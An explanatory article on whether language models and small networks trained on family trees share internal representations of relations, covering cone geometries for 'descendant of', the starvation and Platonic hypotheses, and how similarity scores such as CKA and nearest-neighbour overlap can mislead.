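# Shared representations of relations across language models of different sizes and architectures

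## What it means for two models to represent a relation in the same way

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text. In doing so, it also learns facts about how things are related, such as that Paris is the capital of France or that one person is another's parent. Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a network between its input and its output, including whether different models hold such facts in the same internal form.

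Suppose we ask two models, one with a few hundred million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and one with seventy billion, about the Kennedy family: "Is Joseph an ancestor of Caroline?" Both answer yes, which is correct because Joseph's son John was Caroline's father. We can infer very little from this about how each model reached its answer. Both may arrange the family by generation and line of descent and compare positions. Or the larger model may do this while the smaller one has only memorised that these two names go with "yes".

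### From a family tree to a cloud of points

A knowledge graph is a set of entities and the labelled relations between pairs of them. In the Kennedy graph, the entities are people, and the relations include "parent of", "sister of" and "ancestor of". Relations obey rules. For example, an ancestor of an ancestor is an ancestor, and a parent of a parent is a grandparent. A learner that has the rules can fill in links it has never seen, which it could not do by memorising a list of links. *Generalization from Starvation* (Baek, Li and Tegmark, 2024) therefore defines an encoding, together with the procedure that reads it, as optimal if all such rules hold automatically.

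In the smallest example, the entities are numbers and the only relation is "greater than". If each entity's single coordinate is its own value, the reading procedure can check whether the first coordinate minus the second is positive. When *a* is greater than *b* and *b* is greater than *c*, this procedure also gives the right answer for *a* and *c*, even if the network was never trained on that pair. If each entity instead has a random coordinate and the procedure looks up every pair in a table, it gets all the training pairs right but cannot answer for a new one.

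In a language model, the coordinates come from the network's activations. The model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers called the residual stream, at each token's position. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it, and after the last layer the model turns the vector into probabilities for the next token. The vector at a given position and layer is the model's representation of the input at that point. To get one for Joseph, Baek and colleagues fed in prompts of the form "Is [PersonA] [Relation] of [PersonB]?" and took the residual stream at the last token of the first name. Repeating this for the whole family gives a cloud of points, one per person. The relation lies in how the rest of the network gets from two of these points to a yes or a no, rather than in a point of its own.

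### Why the raw numbers do not match

A simplified example uses two dimensions and three members of a family. Model A represents Joseph as (3, 1), John as (2, 1) and Caroline as (1, −1). The first coordinate is the person's generation, with higher numbers for older generations, and the second is 1 for men and −1 for women. Model B represents the same three people as (−1, 3), (−1, 2) and (1, 1). Each person's vector in A is at a right angle to their vector in B, so the cosine similarity, the usual measure, is zero for all three. Someone who learned to read generation from the first coordinate in A and did the same in B would conclude that Caroline was the eldest.

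However, B is just A rotated by 90 degrees. The distances are the same (1 between Joseph and John, √5 between John and Caroline, √8 between Joseph and Caroline), and B's later layers were trained on B's own coordinates, so they read generation from the second coordinate and get the right answer. One could also rotate the whole residual stream of a real transformer, the standard design for language models. After some adjustments to the normalisation steps, changing every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream to match the rotation would give the same output for every text. So there is no particular reason to expect two training runs that start from different random values, or seeds, to end up in the same orientation.

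*Features of SAEs are universal* (McCann, 2026) compares nine copies of the 70-million-parameter model Pythia-70M, trained from different seeds. It uses sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. From the second block onward, one copy's dictionary reconstructed another copy's raw activations worse than guessing the average vector would. After a single fitted rotation, it recovered between 0.85 and 0.99 of the variance.

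The failure is convincing, but the success after rotation is probably less informative than it looks. In the post's own baseline, the dictionary also recovers 0.94 to 0.98 of random noise that has the right mean and covariance. A high score after rotation therefore shows that the two clouds have the same overall shape, but not that the same concept sits in the same place in both. The post is also the work of one independent researcher, has not been peer reviewed, and covers models only up to 70 million parameters.

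### Which transformations to allow

If two models represent a relation in "the same" way, that has to mean "the same up to some transformation", and the strength of the claim depends on which transformations we allow.

Permutations, which only reorder the units of a layer, are the narrowest class of interest. They suit comparisons of individual neurons, because swapping two neurons along with their weights doesn't change a network's behaviour. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four copies of an image classifier from different seeds, all about 59% accurate, and looked for each unit's best match in another copy by correlating their activity over a large set of images. In the first layer, some units had matches with correlations near 1, while for others the best correlation was about 0.3. One explanation they gave is that the copies use different numbers of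 units for the same job. If one network represents human faces with six filters and another with five, one filter has no match even though both networks represent faces.

That is a reason to allow rotations, which can mix units without changing distances or angles. If a rotation maps one cloud of points onto another, the two clouds differ only in orientation.

An affine map multiplies a vector by a matrix and then adds a fixed vector, $h \mapsto hP + b$. Unlike a rotation, it can also stretch and shear, and it can connect spaces of different width. Comparing models of different sizes usually requires this, since the residual stream has 512 dimensions in Pythia-70M and 768 in Pythia-160M. Straight lines stay straight under an affine map, but distances can change. If we add Joseph's wife Rose to model A at (3, −1), Joseph's nearest neighbour is John, at distance 1, and Rose is at distance 2.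 If we then shrink the second coordinate to a tenth, Rose becomes the nearest, at 0.2, although we can still read generation off the first coordinate exactly as before.

Affine maps are flexible enough to produce misleading matches. In two dimensions, an affine map can send any three points that don't lie on a line to any other three points, so a match for Joseph, John and Caroline was guaranteed. In general, the limit is one more point than there are dimensions. An affine map from a 512-dimensional space can send 513 points in general position anywhere, and few family trees have that many people. A perfect fit on the people used to fit the map is therefore evidence of a shared representation only if the map also works on people or text left out of the fitting.

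If the map between two models can be any nonlinear function, the claim that they represent a relation in the same way is nearly empty. As long as each model gives different people different vectors, some function takes model A's vector for each person to model B's vector for the same person. A lookup table would do this even if B's vectors were random, so the match could come entirely from the map rather than from any structure in the model. *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) therefore states the usual inference as a conditional, that the models encode information similarly if the map between them is "sufficiently simple". The paper uses affine maps, but which maps count as simple enough is a matter of judgement.

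Baek and colleagues define equivalence more broadly than their experiments test it. They call two representations equivalent if an invertible map turns one into the other and leaves all the predictions unchanged. For "greater than", any map that preserves order qualifies, so the coordinates −3.14, 1.41 and 3.14 are equivalent to 1, 2 and 3, even though the first three are unevenly spaced and no affine map connects the two sets. In their experiments, they fit an affine map, sometimes with a small quadratic term, and measure how accurate the later part of one model is when given the other's transformed vectors.

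### Four claims that sound alike

Even with the transformations settled, "these models represent family relations in the same way" can mean several things.

The claim that two models represent a relation in the same way can be a claim about neighbour structure, meaning which inputs lie near each other. Yao and Feucht (2024), in the teaching notebook *Universality*, distinguish this from the claim that models converge on the same vectors. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis is about neighbour structure, and Brbic Lab's *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* finds that only the local part of the hypothesis holds up well after correcting for model size. Some papers call neighbour structure "relational structure", but it doesn't show which relation a model represents. For example, knowing that Joseph lies near John doesn't tell us whether the model treats Joseph as John's father,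 son or brother.

Saying that two models represent a relation in the same way can mean that their directions match. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a model encodes a concept as a direction in its activation space, as model A does with generation and gender. Two models can have matching directions but different neighbours, as the squashed version of model A shows. Correlation alone doesn't show that two directions match. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) point out in *Zoom In* that a fur detector and a detector for dogs' bodies would be highly correlated without being the same feature.

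The claim may instead be about the relation itself, meaning how a model gets "ancestor of" from a pair of vectors. Two models can share directions for generation and gender and still do this differently. In model A, a brother of Joseph's would have the same vector as Joseph, because they have the same generation and gender, but the brother is not Caroline's ancestor. A model needs some further structure to keep lines of descent apart, and more than one structure would work.

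Finally, two models might run the same algorithm, step by step. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge et al., 2025) compared induction circuits in a transformer and a Mamba model, which has a different design. These circuits continue a pattern from earlier in the text (after one "Rose Kennedy", the next "Rose" makes "Kennedy" likely). The two circuits had analogous structures, but their steps differed slightly because Mamba, unlike the transformer, writes the information about a token into its memory one position late.

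### Strong and weak universality

Universality is the general claim that separately trained networks learn the same representations, either for nearly everything they learn (the strong form) or for only a substantial part of it (the weak form).

In 2015, Li and colleagues asked whether different neural networks learn the same representations, which they called "convergent learning". Olah and colleagues later gave the idea its present name, universality, and made the bolder claim that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They called the claim speculative and their evidence anecdotal, since it consisted mostly of a couple of low-level features, such as curve detectors, that they kept finding in different image-recognition networks. If the strongest version of the claim were true, they wrote, researchers might be able to build a "periodic table" of visual features.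 If it were mostly false, researchers would have to study a handful of important models one at a time. They also considered possibilities between these two.

Later evidence favours a position somewhere in between. Chen and colleagues think the strong form is unlikely and read their own results as support for the weak one. Wang and colleagues took each SAE feature in a Pythia model and searched a Mamba model for the feature whose activity correlated with it best over a million tokens. The average correlation was 0.681, far above what a random dictionary gives. It was 0.725 for two Pythia models trained from different seeds, and only 0.806 for two SAE dictionaries trained on the same Pythia model, so much of the shortfall comes from the SAEs rather than from differences between the models. That makes it hard to say how much two models share, and *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison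 of neural representations* (2026) still describes the field as lacking principled tools for separating what models share from what they don't.

Baek and colleagues applied the claim to knowledge graphs in 2024. They reported "hints of universality", meaning equivalent representations in networks with a hundred to a billion parameters. The revised paper has a narrower title, *Investigating Representation Universality: Case Study on Genealogical Representations*, and its abstract describes evidence that "might support" universality of graph representations.

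### Size, family and architecture

A match between two models is more surprising when they have less in common. Models in the same family come from one developer and share a design and most of their training data, so Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B differ in little besides size. Llama, which comes from another developer, also differs from Pythia in its training data and usually in its tokenizer, which splits text into tokens.

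The OPT, Pythia, Mistral and Llama models in *Investigating Representation Universality* are all decoder-only transformers, so their architectures do not differ deeply, although the abstract refers to "diverse architectures". These models predict each token from the ones before it, and their attention layers let every position draw directly on all earlier positions. Mamba is a state-space model. It has no attention layers and instead carries information forward in a state that it updates token by token, although its blocks, like a transformer's, read from and add to a residual stream. Wang and colleagues' main pair of models is a fairly clean test of architecture, because the two have similar sizes, the same tokenizer and the same training text.

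The smallest models in the range from a hundred to a billion parameters are multilayer perceptrons, which have no attention and which Baek and colleagues trained only on a family tree, not on text. A Llama model differs from them in size, architecture, training data and task all at once.

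## Small networks trained on family trees

Nobody knows in advance how a language model should represent a family, and Baek and colleagues conclude in *Investigating Representation Universality* that this lack of a ground truth makes the question hard to study. Small networks trained only on a family tree are easier to study because researchers can train hundreds of copies and plot every vector. For at least one relation, they can also write down a correct geometry by hand and count how many copies learned it.

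### Hinton's two families

In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) trained a network on two family trees with the same shape, one English and one Italian, each containing twelve people. The network received a person and a relation, such as "Colin" and "aunt", and had to switch on one output unit for each person who fitted (two here, since Colin has two aunts). With twelve relations, the two trees contain 104 facts of this kind.

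The input had one unit per person and one per relation, so it did not indicate which people were alike. All 24 person units fed into the same six units, whose activity was the network's representation of the person. Later layers combined this representation with a six-unit code for the relation to produce the answer.

Hinton ran the experiment twice from different random weights, each time training the network on 100 facts and testing it on the other four. The network got all four right in one run and three in the other. Eight answers are very little data, but the test was harder than it sounds because the first person in each test fact had appeared in training only with other answers. A network that relied on which names occur together would have favored those answers over the right one.

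The six units suggest how the network did this. One unit separated the English from the Italians, and most of the others ignored nationality, so each English person had nearly the same code as their Italian counterpart. Another unit encoded generation, with an intermediate activity level for the middle generation, and another encoded the branch of the family. None of these features was explicit in the training facts. Such features let a network store rules instead of individual facts. For example, if the first person is old and the relation is "husband", then the second person is old too.

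None of the six units encoded sex, which surprised Hinton at first. He reasoned that each of the twelve relation words already determines the sex of the answer (an aunt is a woman), so the sex of the first person adds nothing. The features therefore depended on the relations in the list as well as on the family, since encoding sex would have helped if the list had included "spouse".

Hinton's network generalised poorly when many facts were missing from training. Paccanaro and Hinton (2001) reported in *Learning hierarchical structures with Linear Relational Embedding* that their method generalised better on family relationships than any earlier published method. It represents each person as a vector and each relation as a matrix, and multiplying a person's vector by the matrix gives a vector close to that of the related person. The design therefore gives relations a simple, fixed form, whereas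 Hinton's earlier network had to learn its own.

### One vector per person and a small decoder

Baek and colleagues also let the network find its own form, but they gave it a different task. Their network receives two people and returns, for each relation, the probability that it holds between them. Every person $i$ has a vector $\mathbf{E}_i$ of adjustable numbers, and a small multilayer perceptron, the decoder, computes $\mathbf{p}(\mathbf{E}_i, \mathbf{E}_j)$ from two of these vectors. Training on a random part of the pairs adjusts the vectors and the decoder together. A person has the same vector in either position, whereas in Hinton's network the first person and the answer had separate codes. The relations have no vectors, so whatever the network learns about "descendant of" must be stored in the decoder's weights and in the arrangement of the people's vectors.

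The authors used the Kennedy, Nehru-Gandhi and Rothschild family trees. For each tree, they trained networks from 200 random initialisations for 3,000 steps, once on "descendant of" alone and once on 18 relations.

An optimal representation, together with its decoder, guarantees all the rules that the relations obey. Formally, such a rule is a statement that contains only relations, logical connectives and quantifiers. Transitivity is one:

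$$\forall i,j,k:\; R(x_i,x_j)\wedge R(x_j,x_k)\Rightarrow R(x_i,x_k)$$

An optimal solution can still be inaccurate. A decoder that answers "no" to every question about descendants never violates transitivity, so an optimal solution is only interesting if it also fits the data.

Equivalence depends on the invertible maps $g$ that leave every prediction as it was. Together, these maps form the symmetry group of a representation and its decoder:

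$$\mathbf{p}(g(\mathbf{E}_i),g(\mathbf{E}_j))=\mathbf{p}(\mathbf{E}_i,\mathbf{E}_j)\quad\text{for all } i,j$$

For "greater than", the group contains every map that keeps the points in order.

### Why descendants fall in a cone

When Baek and colleagues trained networks on "descendant of" alone, many runs arranged the family in a plane in the same way. If we draw a wedge of a fixed shape and direction with its tip at any person, that person's descendants lie inside it and everyone else lies outside. The authors call this a cone. The wedge may point in any direction and be narrow or wide, but an affine map can always straighten it into a quarter of the plane with one horizontal and one vertical edge. For this straightened version they wrote a reference decoder by hand:

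$$p(\mathbf{E}_i,\mathbf{E}_j)=\sigma(E_{i,1}-E_{j,1})\,\sigma(E_{i,0}-E_{j,0})$$

The subscripts 0 and 1 denote the two coordinates, and $\sigma$ is a sigmoid with trainable steepness that rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals ½ at zero. The product can exceed ½ only if both factors do, which requires $i$ to be ahead of $j$ on both coordinates.

If we count any output above ½ as a yes, this decoder satisfies the rules of descent wherever we put the points. If it gives a yes for $i$ and $j$ and for $j$ and $k$, each gap between $i$ and $k$ is the sum of two positive gaps. Both factors are then even larger, so the decoder also gives a yes for $i$ and $k$. It can't give a yes for a pair in both directions, and it gives a no for a person paired with themselves, because the product is ¼. We can choose whether descendants or ancestors are ahead, since a half-turn of the plane swaps the two. In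 the example that follows, descendants are ahead.

Two numbers per person are enough for a tree of any size, as a simple numbering scheme shows. Suppose Anna has two children, Ben on the left of the diagram and Clara on the right, and Ben has two children, David on the left and Emma on the right. We go through the tree depth-first, following each branch to its end before starting the next, and number people as we reach them, taking left-hand branches first. Then we number everyone a second time, taking right-hand branches first.

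| Person | Parent | Number, left to right | Number, right to left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | none recorded | 1 | 1 |
| Ben | Anna | 2 | 3 |
| David | Ben | 3 | 5 |
| Emma | Ben | 4 | 4 |
| Clara | Anna | 5 | 2 |

Both of Emma's numbers (4, 4) are higher than Ben's (2, 3), and she is his daughter. Her first number is lower than her aunt Clara's (5, 2) and her second is higher, and neither descends from the other. Comparing the numbers this way correctly determines whether one person descends from the other for all ten pairs.

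This works for any family tree because both walks reach a person before any of that person's descendants, so descendants always have two larger numbers. If neither of two people descends from the other, they sit on different branches below their nearest common ancestor. The left-to-right walk finishes the left branch before it starts the right one, and the other walk does the opposite, so each person has the larger number in one of the walks. One number wouldn't be enough, because either Ben or Clara would have the larger number and be wrongly counted as the other's descendant.

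This argument works only if every person has a single recorded parent. If a child has two recorded parents, the family is no longer a tree, and a walk can reach that child by two routes. We can still choose coordinates by hand that work for small cases, but three marriages are enough to make this impossible. An example is the family made up of Joseph Kennedy, his sons John, Robert and Edward, their wives Jacqueline, Ethel and Joan, and one daughter from each marriage (Caroline, Kathleen and Kara).

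None of the wives descends from Joseph, so each must be level with or behind him on at least one coordinate. With three wives and only two coordinates, at least two wives, say Jacqueline and Ethel, must be level with or behind him on the same one. Caroline and Kathleen are Joseph's granddaughters, so they are ahead of him, and therefore of both wives, on that coordinate. But Kathleen does not descend from her aunt Jacqueline, nor Caroline from her aunt Ethel, so on the other coordinate Jacqueline must be at least level with Kathleen, and Ethel at least level with Caroline. Kathleen must also be ahead of her mother Ethel on that coordinate, and Caroline ahead of her mother Jacqueline. Together, these conditions would put Jacqueline ahead of herself, which is impossible.

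So if the graph records both parents, no cone in the plane gets every pair right for a family like this. A cone can still get nearly every pair right, and the criterion Baek and colleagues used allows a few errors.

### How many runs found the cone

To compare a trained network with the reference decoder, or with another trained network, the authors first allow an almost affine transformation of its vectors:

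$$f(\mathbf{E})=\mathbf{b}+\sum_k \mathbf{c}_k E_k+\epsilon\sum_{k,l}\mathbf{d}_{kl}E_kE_l$$

The first two terms form an affine map. The last adds curvature, which the small number $\epsilon$ keeps slight. The equivalence score is the accuracy of one model's decoder on another model's vectors after training such a map between them. Baek and colleagues prefer this to measures that compare only the points, because one decoder can be perfectly accurate on two representations even if people in the family tree have different neighbours in each.

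Each family had 200 initialisations per task:

| Family | "Descendant of": 100% training accuracy | Of these, 99% or better with the reference decoder | 18 relations: 100% training accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy | 123 | 57 | 52 |
| Nehru-Gandhi | 199 | 171 | 194 |
| Rothschild | 190 | 124 | 85 |

The successes are fairly strong evidence. An affine map of the plane has six adjustable numbers and the quadratic term adds six more, far too few to position several dozen people individually. A run that passes almost certainly had something close to a cone before the map was applied.

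However, 66 of the 123 Kennedy runs that fitted their training data perfectly did not pass. The pass rate among such runs was 46% for the Kennedys, 65% for the Rothschilds and 86% for the Nehru-Gandhis, so converging on the cone is common but not guaranteed by a perfect fit.

The table counts accuracy only on the training pairs, so some of the failed runs may have memorised those pairs without finding any structure. Others may have found a different arrangement that generalises just as well, which would be evidence against universality. Still others may have found the cone in a distorted form that the almost affine map can't straighten.

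The five-person tree shows how this last case can arise. Ben, at (2, 3), is exactly halfway between Anna at (1, 1) and David at (3, 5). If the right-to-left numbers 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 are replaced with 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, everyone keeps their place in the order, so the cone rule gives the same answer for every pair. But Ben is now at (2, 4) and David at (3, 16), so the midpoint between Anna and David is (2, 8.5). Affine maps preserve midpoints, so no affine map connects the two versions. In a larger family, a small quadratic term can account for a slight curve but not for this kind of doubling.

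The two versions are equivalent under the paper's definition, because any stretching of either axis that preserves order belongs to the symmetry group of the cone rule. The paper's score tests for a narrower kind of equivalence. A low score therefore doesn't show that two networks differ, though a high score is good evidence that they share a structure, as long as the map has few parameters compared with the number of people. One could find out what the 66 Kennedy runs had learned by fitting an arbitrary increasing function to each axis after the affine map and counting how many more of them pass.

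### Eighteen relations at once

The networks trained on 18 relations had to learn parents, spouses, children, siblings, grandparents, aunts, uncles, nieces, nephews, some in-laws, ancestors and descendants. Networks with different initialisations again learned common features. Plots of the main directions of variation show generation and gender in most runs, and also which people are siblings and which are couples. Scores between pairs of runs were often very high.

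Gender appears here although it was missing from Hinton's units, probably because the question changed. Hinton's network received the word "aunt" and only had to find the right woman. The newer network receives two people and must give separate probabilities for "father" and "mother", so it needs some record of who is male. The networks trained only on "descendant of" don't need gender either, and it isn't obvious how a plane with a cone would represent it. If two networks share features after training on the same questions about the same family, the questions may explain much of the agreement. This matters for language models, which learn about families from text that contains every kind of question at once.

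The evidence is also weaker than for the cone. Nobody has written a reference decoder for the 18 relations, so the networks can only be compared with each other. Baek and colleagues say they do not yet understand how networks process complicated relations such as "uncle" and "brother-in-law". Only 52 of the 200 Kennedy runs fitted all their training data, so the agreement is only among those runs, about a quarter of the total.

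### Intelligence from starvation

Baek and colleagues propose "intelligence from starvation" to explain why networks with different starting points would arrive at the same arrangement. The idea is that a network finds structure when it lacks the resources to memorise.

In this set-up, training shapes the vectors and the decoder together, and the authors argue that the decoder's power affects how the vectors are arranged. A very powerful decoder can memorise the answer for each pair, so it works with any arrangement of people, even a random one, and the vectors don't have to be organised. A very weak decoder can't decode any arrangement well. With a decoder of intermediate power, the network can succeed only if the vectors are easy to decode, and the authors expect the easiest arrangement to be the same from run to run. For a family of 30 people, memorising every answer takes a table of 870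 entries, one for each ordered pair, while the cone needs 60 coordinates and one rule.

The evidence is a set of accuracy curves from models trained on 75% of the data, with decoders up to about 40 layers deep and up to about 300 units wide. The authors ran the depth experiment with and without weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step and so penalises solutions that need large weights. The smallest decoders had poor accuracy even on the training pairs. Training accuracy stayed near 100% for the largest decoders, but their accuracy on unseen pairs fell. Decoders of intermediate size did best, in a range the authors call the Goldilocks zone.

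These curves show that oversized decoders overfit on this task. They are weaker evidence about universality, because test accuracy measures whether a network generalises, and two networks could generalise equally well from different arrangements. A more direct test would measure the share of runs that pass the reference decoder at each size. If starvation produces the cone, that share should also peak at the middle sizes.

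Extending the explanation from small decoders to large models is a further leap, because a model with seventy billion parameters has ample room to memorise every pair of Kennedys. The paper suggests that parameters are still scarce for each task, because a language model has far more to learn than it can memorise and its tasks compete for space. That may be right, but the toy networks had only one family to learn and no competing tasks, so the experiment varied a different kind of scarcity. Training a network on a family tree alongside a growing load of unrelated tasks would test whether competition makes the cone more common. Without such a result, the claim about large models is a conjecture, and the abstract of the revised paper mentions neither starvation nor the toy networks.

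Hinton's network had only six units for 24 people, and he used weight decay to make the weights easier to interpret, so it was under the same general kind of pressure. We can't tell from his experiment whether the tidy features would have appeared without that pressure.

### Geometry without scarcity

Other work suggests that networks may learn similar representations even when limited capacity doesn't force them to. *When Representations Align* (2024) derives a theory of why different architectures learn similar representations. The theory treats the maps from input to hidden representation and from hidden representation to output as arbitrary smooth functions. This assumption is meant to describe large, complex networks whose design hardly constrains what they represent.

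The most direct challenge comes from experiments on memorised graphs in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025). The paper distinguishes two ways to store a graph. In associative memory, each node $u$ has an arbitrary vector $\Phi(u)$, and a separate matrix $W$ records which nodes are linked. The score for going from $u$ to $v$ is $\Phi(u)^T W\,\Phi(v)$. In geometric memory, the arrangement of the vectors encodes the graph, and the score is $\Phi(u)\cdot\Phi(v)$, which is high for nodes that are close in the graph, even if they never appeared together in training.

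The main test graph has a central node with many separate paths of equal length leading from it. Models memorised the individual links and were trained, on three quarters of the paths, to name the first step from the centre towards a given endpoint. On the remaining paths, both a transformer and a Mamba model reached accuracies of up to 100%, in graphs of up to 50,000 nodes. The models had placed the nodes of each path close together, so the first step was the centre's neighbour nearest the endpoint. If they had stored the links as a lookup table, the task would have been very hard to learn, because they would have had to chain as many as ten lookups without feedback on the intermediate steps.

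Further experiments ruled out the obvious explanations for this arrangement. Training on whole paths wasn't necessary, since the geometry also appeared in models trained only on single links. Even small models had room for a lookup table. The same architectures memorised every link by lookup when their vectors were frozen at random starting values. The geometry also appeared in wide models trained without weight decay or dropout (randomly switching units off during training, another common guard against memorising). Ease of learning doesn't explain it either. On small graphs, a lookup table formed within two training steps, while the geometry took about a hundred.

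That counts against starvation as a general explanation, but it doesn't refute it for the family networks, because the tasks differ. Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained on direct links. A tree has one fewer link than it has nodes, so a list of links is already short and a geometry saves no space. Baek and colleagues trained their networks on pairs at any distance, such as great-grandparents and great-grandchildren. The number of pairs grows with the square of the family's size, so the cone is much more compact than a table. Starvation could well make structure more likely there without being its only cause.

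Noroozizadeh and colleagues instead propose a spectral bias, a tendency of training to favour certain broad patterns in the graph. If the graph is written as a matrix $A$, with a 1 for every linked pair of nodes and a 0 elsewhere, the entries of $A^\ell$ count the routes of $\ell$ steps between two nodes. $A^\ell$ has the same eigenvectors as $A$, but each eigenvalue is raised to the power $\ell$, so for long routes the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues dominate. Vectors built mainly from these eigenvectors therefore reflect closeness over many steps, although the training data contained only single steps. In a minimal two-layer model, they trace this bias to simply minimising the prediction error, without any added pressure towards simplicity. They leave open why it happens in deeper models such as transformers.

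If the account holds, it would also explain why separately trained networks agree, since the top eigenvectors depend on the graph and not on the random seed. But it does not yet explain the cone. The score $\Phi(u)\cdot\Phi(v)$ is the same in both directions, and the large path models were trained on each link both forwards and backwards. This kind of geometry can put Joseph near Caroline, but the score alone doesn't determine which of them is the ancestor.

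## Measuring whether two models share a structure

Baek and colleagues could write a reference decoder for "descendant of", but nobody can do that for everything a large language model has learned, so most researchers who compare large models work without one. They feed the same inputs to both models, collect one vector per input from each, and compute a score for how similar the two sets of vectors are. These scores take little compute and work for any pair of models, but a raw score can be high even when the models have nothing in common.

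### Two scores

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares how similar each model makes every pair of inputs. Suppose the matrix $X$ has one row for each of $n$ inputs and contains one model's vectors, and $Y$ contains the other's. After we subtract the average vector from every row, linear CKA is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

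where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. There is an easier way to read this. The table $XX^\top$ lists the inner product of every pair of inputs in one model, and $YY^\top$ does the same for the other. CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables, so it is 1 if one table is a multiple of the other.

Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap (mKNN) uses only the order of the distances. For each input $i$, we list its $k$ nearest neighbours in each model, $N_X(i)$ and $N_Y(i)$, and average the share that the two lists have in common:

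$$\mathrm{mKNN}(X,Y)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)|}{k}$$

The two scores can disagree completely, as three made-up models of four Kennedys show. The first coordinate is generation and the second is sex.

| Person | Model P | Model Q | Model R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joseph | (1, 1.1) | (1.1, 1) | (1, 10) |
| Rose, his wife | (1, −1.1) | (1.1, −1) | (1, −10) |
| John, their son | (−1, 1.1) | (−1.1, 1) | (−1, 10) |
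| Jacqueline, John's wife | (−1, −1.1) | (−1.1, −1) | (−1, −10) |

In P, Joseph's inner products with himself, Rose, John and Jacqueline are 2.21, −0.21, 0.21 and −2.21. In Q they are 2.21, 0.21, −0.21 and −2.21. Everyone else's row contains the same numbers in a different order, so Joseph's row is enough to compute the score:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(P,Q)=\frac{2.21^2-0.21^2-0.21^2+2.21^2}{2.21^2+0.21^2+0.21^2+2.21^2}\approx 0.98$$

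However, with $k=1$ the mKNN of P and Q is zero. Joseph's nearest neighbour in P is John, at distance 2, with Rose at 2.2. In Q his nearest neighbour is Rose, and the other three people's nearest neighbours switch in the same way. Between P and R, everyone keeps the same nearest neighbour, so mKNN is 1, but CKA drops to 0.78 because sex dominates the inner products in R.

CKA can therefore miss a change in which points are nearest if the overall pattern stays much the same, while mKNN doesn't measure how far away the neighbours are or how the other points are arranged. Rotating a representation or rescaling it uniformly changes neither score, but stretching one axis can change both. P, Q and R differ only by such stretches, so a low score doesn't rule out an exact affine match.

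Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), an older method, ignores all invertible linear changes, but it has trouble with wide models because a linear map can fit almost anything once there are about as many dimensions as inputs. In simulations by Brbic Lab, the average CCA score of unrelated data peaked when the two numbers were about equal.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) prompted much of the current interest in these scores. It proposed that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever their objectives, data and modalities (kinds of input, such as text or images). The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave. Images and texts are like shadows of the same world, and a good enough model of either would have to recover that world.

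Huh and colleagues suggest that fewer representations are suitable for a model that has to solve more tasks, and that a larger model is more likely to find the best one. They therefore expect extra capacity to make models' representations more similar. This is nearly the opposite of "intelligence from starvation", in which Baek and colleagues expect networks to form similar representations because they are short of capacity.

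They first compared 78 vision models that differed in architecture, objective and training data. They grouped the models by performance on a benchmark of varied visual tasks and measured nearest-neighbour overlap on photographs of places. The models that did well on the benchmark had closely matching representations, while those of the weak models varied more.

The comparison between vision and language models used Wikipedia images with their captions, because a language model can't take an image as input. The vision model received the image, the language model received the caption, and each pair counted as one input. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models, in a roughly linear relationship. Language models that matched the vision model DINOv2 more closely also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics.

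The match itself was weak. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the measurement in *Back into Plato's Cave* for DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA, a 3-billion-parameter language model, and found an mKNN of 0.135 with $k=10$ and 1,024 image-caption pairs. This means the two models shared an average of 1.35 of an input's ten nearest neighbours. Random lists would share about 0.1, so the overlap is above chance, but the hypothesis relies more on the overlap increasing with model capability than on how large it is.

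### Why unrelated models score above zero

A rise in similarity scores with model size is evidence of convergence only if nothing else about larger models raises the scores. Brbic Lab showed in 2026 that greater width and depth raise them even without convergence.

The effect of width is easiest to see in a calculation with idealised random data. Suppose two unrelated models each give every input a vector of $d$ independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. An input's inner product with itself is then about $d$. Its inner product with any other input averages zero and has a typical size of $\sqrt d$. The squares in one row of the table therefore add up to about $d^2$ for the input paired with itself and about $nd$ for all the others. When we compare the two models' tables, the entries for different inputs cancel out on average because they are unrelated. But the large entry for the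 input with itself is in both tables, so

$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{chance}}\approx\frac{d^2}{d^2+nd}=\frac{d}{n+d}$$

With 1,000 inputs, the formula gives 0.43 for models with 768 dimensions and 0.80 for models with 4,096. Plotted against model size, these scores would show steady convergence even though the models share nothing. With 30 inputs, about the number of people in a small family tree, 4,096 dimensions give 0.99. When $d$ is small compared with $n$, the formula reduces to the baseline of order $d/n$ that Brbic Lab derived.

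Large width also makes real agreement harder to detect. Suppose two models have a true CKA of 0.25, meaning the score they would get with unlimited inputs. Under the same approximations, their measured score is $(d+0.25n)/(d+n)$, which is about 0.85 for 4,096 dimensions and 1,000 inputs. Unrelated models would score about 0.80, so this substantial relationship raises the score by only 0.05.

Real activations have lower chance scores because a few directions usually carry most of the variance. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal direction, the effective number of dimensions is $(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2/\sum_i\lambda_i^2$, which replaces $d$ in the formula. A layer with 4,096 dimensions but only 50 effective ones would have a chance score of about 0.05 with 1,000 inputs. But the problem doesn't go away. Among pairs of real vision models tested on the same 1,024 images, Brbic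 Lab found a correlation of 0.88 between the models' combined width and the CKA score that chance could produce.

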